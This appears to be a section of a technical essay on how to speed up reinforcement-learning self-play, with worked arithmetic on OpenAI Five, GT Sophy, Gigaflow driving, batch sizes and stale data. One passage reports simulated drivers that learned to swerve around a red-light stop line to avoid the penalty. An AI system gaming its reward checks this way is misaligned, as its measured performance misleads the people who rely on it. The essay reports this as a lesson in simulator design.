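They also trained an AlphaZero-style program on Reversi, once with the Ludax environment and once with PGX, a collection of hand-written GPU games whose Reversi runs slightly faster. Each run covered about 57 million moves and took about three hours on one A100 GPU. PGX shortened training by only about 1.5%, because both versions spent most of their time running and updating the network. The search used 32 visits per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800, so the network's share of the training time was probably not unusually large.

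The trained programs also provide the main evidence that the Ludax rules are correct. Programs trained in Ludax improved at nearly the same pace as those trained in PGX and did about equally well against the same opponent. This comparison would probably expose a serious error in the Reversi rules, but it could miss a mistake in a rare position, and it doesn't test any of the other games. The replay of 10,000 human games in Generals.io is a much stricter check.

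Karten and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing environments as faster code. They report that this cost between $0.05 and about $6 per environment, although the highest figure is an extrapolation from part of the work. The speedups varied widely, depending mostly on how slow the original was. The GPU version of Pokémon battles reached 500 million steps per second with random moves, about 23,000 times as many as Pokémon Showdown, the program it replaced. But Showdown is a server for people playing online, and the baseline was a single process on one CPU thread. A Game Boy emulator became only about 1.5 times as fast in training, and a simulated running robot was only 1.04 times as fast as in MJX, an existing GPU simulator from Google.

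Small mistakes in a translation can add up over thousands of steps, so Karten and colleagues checked each translation at four levels. They tested individual rules, then combinations of rules, and then complete episodes in the old and new versions with identical random numbers and actions. Finally, they trained players in each version and tested them in the other. For the running robot, the language model made 42 attempts using only comparisons of complete episodes and still hadn't found errors such as a wrong sign in one of the forces. It succeeded in 5 attempts when it also had tests of the individual parts.

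The final check is less convincing for the robot than Karten and colleagues suggest. They report that all five environments passed, counting two versions as equivalent if a player's average score differed by less than 100 points. But robots trained in the new version scored 1,026 there and 1,133 in the old one, a difference of 107. The Pokémon result is more convincing because each trained player won the same share of its games in both versions, to three decimal places.

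Even a perfect translation speeds up training less as the network grows. Karten and colleagues cite earlier findings that the environment often takes 50–90% of training time. In their fast single-agent versions, the environment took at most 4% once the network had 200 million weights. By Amdahl's law, removing that 4% would speed up training by about 4%.

### Language models as players

Several groups now train large language models by self-play. In *SPIRAL* (2025), the models play zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, in text environments from the TextArena collection. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses self-play to train models in reasoning without outside training data, and a Python program runs the code involved. *SPADE* (2026) continues this work with artificial environments that are executable programs.

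A rough calculation shows that running the player in a text game takes much more computation than applying the rules. For every token, or piece of a word, that it writes, a language model does one multiplication and one addition for nearly every weight. A model with 32 billion weights that writes 1,000 tokens before each move therefore needs about 6 × 10^13 operations per move. AlphaGo Zero's larger network needed about as many for a full search of 1,600 visits. But AlphaGo Zero had to apply the rules of Go throughout that search, while the language model's environment applies the rules only once, after the model finishes writing.

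Timing measurements for language models come from reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics or programming, rather than from self-play. The cycle is similar: the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training updates the weights. In three production workloads that *Seer* (2025) describes, writing the answers took 63–87% of the time. At 87%, eliminating the time spent on everything else, including the updates, would make training only about 15% faster. *RL in the Wild* (2025) gives a share of over 80% for programming tasks but only 30–40% for some video-understanding tasks. With a 32-billion-weight model, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49% for one workload and 58% for a version with longer answers.

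More arithmetic power doesn't necessarily help a model write its answers faster. The model produces tokens one after another, and the GPU has to read the weights from memory repeatedly as it does so. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory speed is the main limit, and one round of writing answers typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a 32-billion-weight model.

The environment can still slow training when it is more than a few rules. *RollArt* (2025) examines language models that act step by step inside other software. An average iteration took 366 seconds, of which generating text took 54%, updating the model 23%, and starting the environments 15%. Instant start-up would have made training about 18% faster. When some environments failed to respond in time, the average iteration rose to 513 seconds, and resetting environments, which faster GPUs would not have sped up, took 78% of the phase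 in which the model acts.

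## Games and machines that run on their own clock

Straka and colleagues could speed up Generals.io because its rules are simple enough to rewrite. Nobody can speed up the flight of a ball or the movement of a robot arm, and some video games run only at the pace meant for human players. In these environments, an hour of play takes an hour, so the speed factor stays at 1. It is one of two numbers that determine how fast a program can gather experience:

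hours of experience per hour = number of copies × speed factor

With the speed factor fixed, only more copies can raise this rate, and each copy is another console, car or robot.

Adding copies doesn't make any single game shorter, however. Suppose each update of the network needs at least one finished game played with the latest weights. Then

total time ≥ number of updates × length of a game / speed factor

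If each update has to wait for a six-minute game played in real time, 1,000 updates take at least 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. With a million consoles running at once, each update could draw on a million games instead of one. That might reduce the number of updates needed, but 1,000 updates would still take at least 100 hours.

A program can get below this minimum by staggering its games so that some are always about to end, as Braun's chess program did. But the early moves of each game then come from outdated weights.

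It can also learn from a game before the game ends. To do so, it adds up the rewards from the next n steps and uses the network's own prediction for everything after them:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards, sₙ is the situation after n steps, and V(sₙ) is the predicted total of future rewards. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. TD-Gammon's learning rule used the same idea. With seven steps per target and ten steps per second, a target is ready after 0.7 seconds. Waiting for new targets before each of 1,000 updates would therefore take about 12 minutes instead of 100 hours.

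In practice the saving is smaller, because V is wrong at first. If the only reward comes at the end of a game, some games have to finish before V can reflect anything about winning, and that information then takes many more updates to reach the predictions for earlier positions. The method works best when rewards arrive throughout the game.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Wurman, Barrett and colleagues trained an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation 4 game with realistic car physics. The game ran only on consoles, and the researchers could not change its speed, as Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) explains.

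Running more copies was easier, since each console could run 20 cars at once. For time trials, in which each car tries to set a fast lap, Wurman and colleagues used ten consoles for about 8 days. For racing against other cars, they used 21 consoles for 7 to 12 days. In both cases, one console mostly tested the agent instead of collecting training data.

Ten consoles with 20 cars each produce about 200 hours of driving per hour. The time-trial agent had driven for more than 45,000 hours by the time its lap times stopped improving. That much driving takes a little over 9 days at this rate, but would have taken five years with a single car.

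Most of the training time went into the last small improvements. According to Sony AI, the agent could complete slow laps after an hour and matched the game's built-in drivers after eight. After a day it was close to the fastest tenth of human players, but it took another eight to ten days to become consistently faster than all of them. Training time also varied by chance. Wurman and colleagues ran the training 15 times on one track, Lago Maggiore, with different random starting weights. Every run reached superhuman lap times, most within 10 days, but the slowest took 25.

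The agent received a reward at every step for its progress along the track, with penalties for hitting walls or leaving the course. It took ten steps per second and learned from targets seven steps long. Updates could begin once the program had stored 40,000 steps, which 200 cars produce in about 20 seconds. The program kept up to 10 million recent steps in a replay buffer, so it could learn from the same driving more than once.

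The value of γ was 0.9896, so a reward ten seconds away counted about 65% less than an immediate one. This suits cornering, where the effects of braking too late show up within seconds, better than it suits strategy. Wurman and colleagues report that GT Sophy was weak at strategy. For example, it would try to pass an opponent who was about to slow down for a penalty, when an experienced driver might have waited. The short horizon may be part of the reason, but they didn't test this.

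A Go position stays the same while a program chooses its move, but a racing car keeps moving. GT Sophy's network ran on a separate computer that read the state of the race and sent back a steering and throttle or brake command every 0.1 seconds. Communication and computation together took about 23–30 milliseconds. When the connection lagged, a step could last too long and distort the measured progress, so Wurman and colleagues left such steps out of the training data. They also retrained the time-trial agent with artificial delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds; 250 milliseconds is at the upper end of professional athletes' reaction times. All three versions still set superhuman lap times.

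A fixed clock also limits how much computation can go into each decision. AlphaGo Zero's search took 0.4 seconds a move in self-play, and GT Sophy had to make four decisions in that time. A larger network or a deeper search helps in a real-time game only if it finishes before the next command is due.

The time trials involved no opponents, so they were not self-play. For racing, Wurman and colleagues found that practice against only copies of itself prepared the agent badly for racing people. A human driver may brake slightly earlier for a corner than the agent would, and an agent that has never encountered this runs into the car ahead and receives a penalty. They therefore used a mixture of opponents, including agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. Agents that trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, and those that trained against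 an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Wurman and colleagues don't report what share of the opponents were copies or earlier versions of the agent, so it's unclear how much of GT Sophy's skill came from self-play.

Some skills also can be practised only in situations that seldom arise. In a slingshot pass, a car follows closely behind another on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. The opportunity may come a few times in a race or not at all. Wurman and colleagues started cars in such situations, with several groups on the track at once. This gave the agent more useful practice in each hour of console time, though the game ran no faster.

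In July 2021, GT Sophy beat three of the world's best players in time trials on three tracks, by margins of 0.2 to 1.8 seconds a lap. Four copies of it then lost a team competition to four top Japanese players, 86 points to 70. After changes to the training and the opponents, and with a larger network, GT Sophy won the rematch in October, 104 to 52. The two team competitions are a small sample. The time trials are stronger evidence, because GT Sophy drove 100 laps on each track, and only one of the three players had a best lap on any track that fell within its range of times.

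Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that the team eventually had access to more than 1,000 consoles, which it used to test many research ideas in parallel. At 10 to 21 consoles per run, that is enough for roughly 50 to 100 experiments at once. The extra consoles sped up the research even though a single run still took a week or more.

GT Sophy became a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7 in November 2023, and by 2025 it could drive well over 500 cars. Sony AI also reports on a newer agent that drives using only camera images and motion sensors, without data on the other cars' exact positions. It finished first against 19 opponents in all three test settings, even when it started last.

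### Driving in a simulator

Driving on real roads can't be sped up either, and a beginner's mistakes can kill people. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, avoided both problems by training driving programs in Gigaflow, a simulator developed at Apple. Gigaflow gives the driving program points along the lanes and road edges, and the sizes, positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but doesn't simulate what the road looks like.

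A single network with about six million weights controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each receives rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, running red lights and similar faults. The sizes of these vary at random, so some drivers are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. None can see another's settings, so the network has to learn to cope with all of them.

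The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on one computer with eight GPUs. A fleet of 1,000 real cars driving day and night would take nine and a half years to drive that far. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the whole run.

Gigaflow's reported speed of 360,000 times real time is the combined speed of all the road users it simulates. It evaluates about 2.6 million of them in one batch. If that batch contains each road user once, a single car drives for only about 0.14 simulated seconds per real second, a seventh of real speed. The figures for Generals.io and Gigaflow in the table below are estimates from the published training rates.

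| System | Copies at once | Speed factor | Hours of experience per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generals.io agent, final training run | 2,048 games | 16 | 33,000 |
| Gigaflow | 2.6 million road users | 0.14 | 370,000 |
| GT Sophy, time trials | 200 cars | 1 | 200 |
| One physical robot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Gigaflow drivers became much more capable with more experience. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 5 billion steps of training, cars starting in the farthest lane usually failed to get through. They sometimes succeeded after 10 billion steps and always did after 100 billion. Gigaflow simulates 100 billion steps in about 23 hours. GT Sophy's ten consoles would have needed nearly five years to produce as much driving.

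Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the finished driver in three other simulators. CARLA uses hand-designed scenarios, while nuPlan and Waymax use situations recorded on real roads. The driver beat the best earlier programs in all three, including those built specifically for each test. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the driver's fault. Most of the rest came from unavoidable behaviour by the simulated traffic or from scenarios that began mid-collision.

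In Gigaflow, with every driver set to prioritise safety, the program averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Every other driver was the same careful program, so this is weak evidence of how it would drive among people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that all their work was done in simulation.

### The gap between simulator and reality

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to train a similar driver for the real streets of Tartu, Estonia, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They used a detailed map of the city and a different simulator, PufferDrive. Their drivers did much worse than Gigaflow's in CARLA, scoring about 30 out of 100 on one set of routes where Gigaflow's had scored 93. Their networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and trained on less driving, so scale may explain part of the difference. Gigaflow had also trained on altered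 versions of CARLA's own maps, which made the test more familiar to its driver.

Several of the problems came from the simulator, though. In early experiments, the cars took sharp curves at speeds impossible on a real road, so Sisask and colleagues had to add a limit on tyre grip. They also had to vary how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, by up to 10% up or down, without showing the network the current value. Without this variation, the drivers steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

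The traffic lights had a subtler flaw. At a red light, the training simulator penalized drivers for crossing a line drawn across the lane entering the junction. Some drivers learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and go around the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed in CARLA. Most of the others happened because the two simulators defined a violation differently. CARLA counted a violation when the light turned red after a car had already crossed the line, but the training simulator did not.

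More training would not fix these errors, and a short calculation shows why. Let J_sim be a driver's average score in the simulator and J_real its average score on the road. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than ε for any driver, and training finds a driver whose J_sim is within δ of the best possible. Its J_real can then fall short of the best possible by as much as

δ + 2ε

One ε appears because the simulator may score the trained driver too high by that amount, and the other because it may score the driver that would be best on the road too low by the same amount. More computation reduces δ but not ε. It can even make real driving worse, since a more thoroughly trained driver is more likely to discover a detour around the stop line.

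More computation can help if it goes into a better simulator. A program can train on many variations of tyre grip, steering and sensor noise, which makes the real values more likely to fall within the range it has practised. This takes more experience, which a fast simulator can supply. The simulator can also include more detail. *Pictura* (2026), a paper on self-play from a driver's-eye view, points out that Gigaflow's drivers rely on exact information that few if any on-board sensors could supply. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a simulator that produces images and is still fast enough for self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect realistic images to require much more computation per kilometre, but think that adding enough computers could keep training time the same.

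The behaviour of other people is harder to simulate. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road met one coming from a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the lines from the network changed the outcome in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority, and a human driver who expected the car from the side road to wait could be in danger.

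*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this kind of departure from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. To address it, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) combine self-play with a small amount of human driving data in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Self-play may also not always be the best use of a simulator. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play, in which the same network drove up to ten other vehicles, with training a single learning car. It found no consistent advantage for self-play, even though the self-play versions had received twice as many updates.

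### Table tennis robots

Some skills carry over from a simulator to a physical game. Sony's table tennis robot Ace is an arm with eight joints that tracks the ball with nine cameras. According to Sony AI's 2026 account of GT Sophy, Ace learned its strokes in simulation, and they then transferred to the real robot. TechRadar's *It totally blew my mind* reports that Ace also practised against a virtual version of itself, but not how much of its training this made up.

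The training used a method that Sony AI had also explored with GT Sophy. One network chose the strokes, and a second, called the critic, estimated how well play was going. The critic also received information available only in the simulator. This could speed up learning, and the robot doesn't need the information during a match because it plays without the critic.

In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both against professionals, as Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports. After Sony improved the robot, it beat three of four new opponents in December, losing to one of the two professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. Sony also reports wins against professionals in March 2026.

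These are small numbers of matches, and the comparison with people is only partly fair. Michael Spranger, president of Sony AI, says in the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) that the team kept the robot's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's. But Ace responds in about 20 milliseconds, while Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives roughly 230 milliseconds for elite players.

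Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, reports that twelve teams entered the first table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. A team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 2–0. The robots had to choose their own shots instead of following a fixed sequence of movements.

A robot has to play its test matches in real time, however fast the simulator is. The Generals.io agent could play its rated games online from a laptop, but Ace's seven matches in April 2025 needed a court, umpires and seven skilled opponents. Testing whether a change has made the robot stronger therefore takes far longer.

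### Learned models of the environment

When nobody can write an accurate simulator, a program can learn one from experience. DeepMind's MuZero, first described in 2019, did this for board games and Atari video games. Its search used a neural network in place of the actual rules that AlphaZero's search applied.

The network has three parts. The first turns what the player currently sees into a list of numbers, s₀, that serves as an internal description of the situation. The second takes a description and a possible action and predicts the next description and the reward:

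(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

The third part works like AlphaZero's policy and value network but takes a description as input instead of a position. MuZero trains all three parts together on recorded games. It follows the recorded actions and adjusts the weights so that the predicted rewards, results and move probabilities match the recorded ones. The descriptions don't have to look like a board or a screen, as long as they lead to good predictions.

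With a learned model, the search doesn't have to run at the speed of the real game. A driver can't go back ten seconds in a real race to try another line through a corner, but the model can start from the same situation as often as needed. Faster hardware then lets the program examine more continuations or train on more simulated play, although the real game still produces only one second of experience per second. A learned model offers no such benefit in Go, because the program can already simulate the game exactly from its rules, which take much less computation than a neural network.

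MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess, shogi and Go, but it needed real games to learn from. More recent systems can use recordings instead. DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned a model of the game Minecraft from recorded human play and then practised inside the model. Although it never played the actual game during training, it obtained diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, in a small share of its attempts. But people had to play for thousands of hours to produce the recordings.

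Sony AI's 2026 account describes how a model reduced the need for real experience in Gran Turismo. Residual-MPPI, a method from a group led by researchers at Berkeley, changes how GT Sophy drives without retraining its network. Before each action, the method uses a model to predict where different actions would lead. Adapting the driving style took as few as 100 additional laps, compared with 80,000 for a method that continued training the network. At two minutes a lap, that is a little over 3 hours of driving instead of about 2,700. The comparison applies only to adjusting a driver that was already excellent, and Residual-MPPI needs more computation for every decision.

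A learned model has the same weakness as a hand-written simulator, and its ε depends on the real data behind it. If the recordings contain no skids, the model's predictions about skidding are guesses, and a program that practises inside it may learn to rely on them. This becomes more likely as the program improves, because a faster driver reaches situations that slower drivers never did. The usual remedy is to test the improved program in the real environment, add the results to the data and correct the model. If each round of corrections needs a day of real driving, fifty rounds take fifty days, no matter how fast the model runs.

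## Many copies against one faster run

Even in a game like Go, which can be played as fast as the computer allows, it matters whether the computer does more work per hour by finishing each step sooner or by doing more steps at once. If every part of a training system becomes twice as fast, the same run takes half the time and produces the same player. Doubling the number of chips without making them faster achieves this only if they can divide the work among them, and some of it has to be done in order.

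More machines could have shortened AlphaGo Zero's first run only up to a point. With enough of them, all 25,000 games in a batch could start together, but the batch would still take about 80 seconds, the length of one game. The run's 196 batches would therefore take about 4.4 hours, plus the time for network updates, instead of three days. Adding more machines would not shorten this further, but chips twice as fast would cut the 4.4 hours to 2.2.

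MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests for machine learning hardware, has included a Go program called MiniGo that trains by self-play up to a fixed strength. According to Silverton Consulting's *ai ml dl hardware performance results from mlperf* (2020), training took 30 minutes on a system with 256 A100 GPUs and 17 minutes on one with 1,792. The post gives these times in seconds, but NVIDIA reports this test in minutes. Seven times as many chips made training about 1.8 times as fast. If part of the time is fixed and the rest shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, the fixed part is about 15 minutes. Training took 35 minutes on a system with 512 V100s, an older and slower GPU, which is five minutes longer than on the system with half as many A100s.

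### The critical batch size

The network updates also have to run one after another. AlphaZero's chess run made 700,000 updates with 4,096 positions each. Splitting those positions among more training chips could finish each update sooner, until the chips spent most of their time exchanging results. Beyond that point, extra chips help only if each update uses more positions and the run then needs fewer updates.

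To update the network, the trainer calculates a gradient for each example, which lists how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. The ideal update would use the average gradient over all the positions the network might encounter. The average over a batch is only an estimate of this, and it is noisy because it depends on which positions happen to be in the batch. Averaging over four times as many examples halves the typical size of the noise. Once the noise is small compared with the average gradient, reducing it further hardly changes the update.

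McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. With the best step size, one update reduces the error by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

Here B is the batch size and ΔL_max is the reduction that an exact gradient would give. B_noise, the gradient noise scale, is roughly the variance of the gradients from single examples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update when B is far below B_noise, but adds almost nothing when B is far above it.

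For a whole training run up to a given level of performance, the corresponding formula is

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

S_min is the number of updates that would be necessary even with an enormous batch, and B_crit is the critical batch size, which the theory predicts to be close to the average of B_noise over the run. Multiplying the steps by B gives the number of examples:

examples = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

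where E_min, the smallest number of examples that can reach the goal, equals S_min × B_crit.

| Batch size | Updates needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × B_crit | 11 × S_min | 1.1 × E_min |
| 0.5 × B_crit | 3 × S_min | 1.5 × E_min |
| B_crit | 2 × S_min | 2 × E_min |
| 2 × B_crit | 1.5 × S_min | 3 × E_min |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 × S_min | 11 × E_min |

If there are always enough chips to keep the time per update constant, wall-clock time is proportional to the number of updates, while training compute is proportional to the number of examples. Larger batches therefore raise strength per hour but lower strength per FLOP. The extra compute needed for a given speedup is small below the critical batch size and rises quickly above it. Suppose, for illustration, that AlphaZero's critical batch size in chess had been 4,096, the batch size it used. Doubling the batch would have cut the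 number of updates from 700,000 to 525,000 and the training time from nine hours to six and three quarters, while using 50% more examples.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formula by training networks at many batch sizes. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, separately for each batch size. The curve fitted well on most tasks. The critical batch size ranged from a few dozen examples for a simple image task to between 400 and 8,000 frames for Atari games and about 3 million for a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. It also grew during training, and for the Dota program it was about 50,000 early on. As a network improves, the true gradient gets shorter while the gradients from single examples still vary about as much as before, so finding the right direction takes more examples. A cluster of computers that is too large for the first day of a run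 may so become fully useful a month later.

These results are fairly encouraging for anyone with many chips. McCandlish and colleagues found a noise scale roughly a thousand times larger for Dota than for Atari, but training a Dota player did not take nearly a thousand times as many updates. This suggests that much of the extra computation for harder tasks may be work that chips can do in parallel.

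The formula depends on a well-chosen learning rate. A larger batch gives a more accurate direction, which makes a longer step safe. If the step stays as short as before, much of the benefit is lost. The noise scale is also only a rough guide to the critical batch size. For one-on-one Dota, its average was 300,000, a tenth of the critical batch size measured in training runs.

### OpenAI Five

The full game of Dota 2 was a much larger test. Two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other team's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. The rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, far more than anyone would want to rewrite as array operations. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained a program, OpenAI Five, using many copies of the original game engine. OpenAI ran each copy at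 about half normal speed (a speed factor of 0.5) because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games, so the total play per hour was higher than at full speed.

Like the Generals.io agent, OpenAI Five learned with PPO. It was rewarded for winning and also for things like collecting gold. It played 80% of its training games against its latest weights and the rest against older versions. Training lasted ten months. In April 2019, the program beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none in a version of the game limited to 17 of the 117 heroes. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That figure somewhat overstates its strength, because the human side abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI Five won.

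During those ten months, Berner and colleagues changed the program about every two weeks, partly because the game kept changing. They carried the trained weights over each time because they estimated that restarting after each of some twenty major changes would have taken about 40 months. Afterwards they trained a new player, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. This took two months and about a fifth of the original run's computation, and Rerun won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five.

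Rerun used 51,200 CPUs to run the games, 512 GPUs to choose the moves and another 512 to update the network. Each update used 983,040 time steps, each covering 0.133 seconds of one team's play, for a total of about 36 hours. The system updated roughly every two seconds, so it learned from about 60,000 hours of play per hour. Running the game engine accounted for about 30% of OpenAI Five's cost, which is the most a cheaper engine could have saved. Choosing moves and updating the network each accounted for about another 30%.

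Berner and colleagues compared batch sizes in runs of about a week. The baseline used 122,880 time steps per update. For larger batches, they added machines of every kind in proportion, so that the extra examples came from new games. With Rerun's batch, eight times the baseline, the program needed about 40% as many updates to reach a given level of skill. They concluded that Rerun would have taken about five months instead of two with the smaller batch. Using eight times the machines for 40% of the time takes 3.2 times the total computation.

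The formula for the critical batch size can be applied to this ratio:

(1 + B_crit/122,880) / (1 + B_crit/983,040) = 2.5

Solving for B_crit gives about 268,000. An unlimited batch would then give the maximum speed, 1 + 268,000/122,880, or about 3.2 times the baseline. Doubling Rerun's batch would have raised the speed only from 2.5 to 2.8 times the baseline.

This illustration uses a single ratio, and the true limit was probably higher. Berner and colleagues lacked the resources to search for the best learning rate at each batch size, so the steps may have been too short for the larger batches. The runs also covered only early training, when the critical batch size is smallest. In preliminary work on five-against-five Dota, McCandlish and colleagues measured a noise scale that averaged 24 million over training. If the critical batch size were that large, eight times the batch would give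 7.7 times the speed. Berner and colleagues saw the benefit grow as the program became more skilled, and they suspected that the smaller batch would have needed more than five months.

### Stale data and repeated data

When thousands of machines play while others update the network, some of the data comes from outdated weights. At first, the Dota system sent each game's data to the trainer only after the game ended, which could take up to two hours. By then the trainer had made thousands of updates. Berner and colleagues found that learning from such old data was often useless or even harmful.

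They then had the machines send data every 256 time steps, which took about a minute at half speed, and load new weights about as often. The trainer published a new version of the weights after every 32 updates, also about once a minute, so most data was at most one version old. To test how much the data's age mattered, they held the data back in a queue. A delay of about eight versions, only a few minutes in a run of months, slowed learning considerably.

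Staleness depends on how many updates happen while the data is on its way. If the trainer becomes twice as fast and the games do not, data that is a minute old is twice as many versions out of date. This problem does not arise if everything speeds up equally.

Waiting for completely fresh data doesn't solve the problem either. In a comparison by Berner and colleagues, a system that waited took nearly three times as long to reach a given skill level as one that let playing and training overlap, though both needed about the same number of updates.

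The Dota program also learned badly from repeated data. Berner and colleagues reduced the number of machines playing games but left the trainer unchanged, so it reused data more often. When it used each time step two or three times on average, learning took about twice as long. With an eighth of the game machines, it used each time step about six times and never learned to play competently. The normal system used each time step about once on average, but because the trainer picks its examples at random, it used some twice and others never. Doubling the game machines brought a small improvement over this system. More copies of the game are therefore worth having as long as the trainer is repeating data, especially since they run on CPUs, which are often cheaper than GPUs.

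Braun's chess program reused its positions about four times and still learned from much older data, which averaged about 27 versions old late in the run. The learning method probably explains the difference. PPO updates the network based on the moves it made, and relies on the current network choosing among them in nearly the same way. The chess program's network is trained to match the result of a search, and a search from two hours ago can still be better than the network's own first choice. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

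### More environments in recent experiments

More recent work has examined the effects of running more copies of the environment on GPUs. None of the following experiments used self-play, but most used PPO, as OpenAI Five did.

With PPO, the amount of data in each round is the number of copies multiplied by the number of steps each copy runs before the network changes. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, compared two ways of collecting 1,024 steps on ten Atari games. Running 128 copies for 8 steps each led to better play than running 8 copies for 128 steps each, with the same total amount of experience. The 128 copies were in more varied situations, because consecutive steps of one game look much alike. Short stretches also take less time when all the copies run at once, because each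 copy plays only 8 steps in order instead of 128. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) applied a different learning method to tasks with safety limits. Adding copies again gave higher rewards than lengthening the stretches in most cases, and it took less time.

More copies can also offset the harm from reusing data. Mayor and colleagues found that the programs played worse when they trained on each batch eight times instead of four, but that doubling the number of copies fully restored their performance.

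However, the copies have to differ. If thousands of games start at the same moment and the network learns from short stretches, the first batches contain only openings, the next only middlegames, and so on. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes starting the copies at different times so that each batch covers all stages of the task.

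Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found that the number of copies can affect the highest level a program reaches. In their main test, a program had to solve randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. With about 2,000 copies, the usual setting, it stopped improving before 10 billion steps and then got worse. With more than a million copies on 128 GPUs, it kept improving up to a trillion steps and reached a much higher level.

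Their explanation again involves noise. In each round, PPO collects a set of experiences and changes the network to fit them. If the set is small and the change is large, the network adapts to accidents of that set and the next round undoes the change, so the program keeps changing without getting better. To check this, Beukman and colleagues took robot-control programs that had stopped improving and limited how far the network could move away from its earlier versions. The programs immediately started improving again, so the networks had not lost the ability to learn.

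The formula from McCandlish and colleagues leaves this effect out because it compares batch sizes that all reach the same level. A run that has stopped improving never reaches the level of the larger one. Its owner can still avoid this by limiting the changes more strictly, which slows learning, or by letting the 2,000 copies collect as much data before each round as the larger system does. Collecting that much data would take about 512 times as long, or three weeks for what the larger system collects in an hour.

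More copies do little to speed up the updates. Beukman and colleagues got the most reliable results by keeping the batch for each update small and making more updates per round. In tests on simulated robots, earlier researchers had used 24,576 copies and batches of 98,304 steps. Reducing the batches to 16,384 steps clearly improved the results but required six times as many updates, one after another. This would have taken too long for the run of a trillion steps, so Beukman and colleagues accepted that the program would learn somewhat less from each step. Each round had 512 times as much data as in the usual setting. They divided this data into 32 times as many updates, with batches 16 times as large.

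The analysis covers tasks with frequent rewards, while a Go program receives one result per game. A self-play program also faces an opponent that changes with every update. The noise argument should still apply to self-play, but these experiments don't show how many copies of a board game would be enough.

### Parallel visits within one search

A program can also use parallel hardware to choose a single move faster. It starts several visits at once, without waiting for the result of each, and temporarily marks the paths already in use as less attractive so that the visits don't all go to the same place.

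Braun measured the cost of this in matches against Stockfish, with 1,000 visits per move and an unchanged network.

| Visits in parallel | Rating | Duration of the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,823 | 18.1–18.5 minutes |
| 4 | 2,804 | 3.4–3.8 minutes |
| 16 | 2,778 | 1.3–1.8 minutes |

Sixteen parallel visits made the match about eleven times as fast and lowered the rating by 45 Elo points, which is within the margin of error. In separate tests, each doubling of parallel visits lowered the rating by 6.4 ± 4.7 points. At only 100 visits per move, however, sixteen parallel visits lowered it by about 235 points.

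Much of this difference comes from how many times the search can react to what it has found. In groups of sixteen, 100 visits make about six rounds. The program chooses the first sixteen continuations knowing almost nothing, and after five more rounds it has to move. Many of its visits go to poor moves only because the better paths were already in use. With 1,000 visits there are about 62 rounds, so the search can correct its early choices, and it would have examined many of the weaker continuations anyway.

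For a program that plays against a clock, running visits in parallel usually improves play overall if the search is deep enough. Braun found that doubling the number of visits added about 81 Elo points in the middle of the range he tested. A search that runs eleven times as fast can double its visits more than three times in the same period, which should gain far more than the 45 points lost by running them in parallel.

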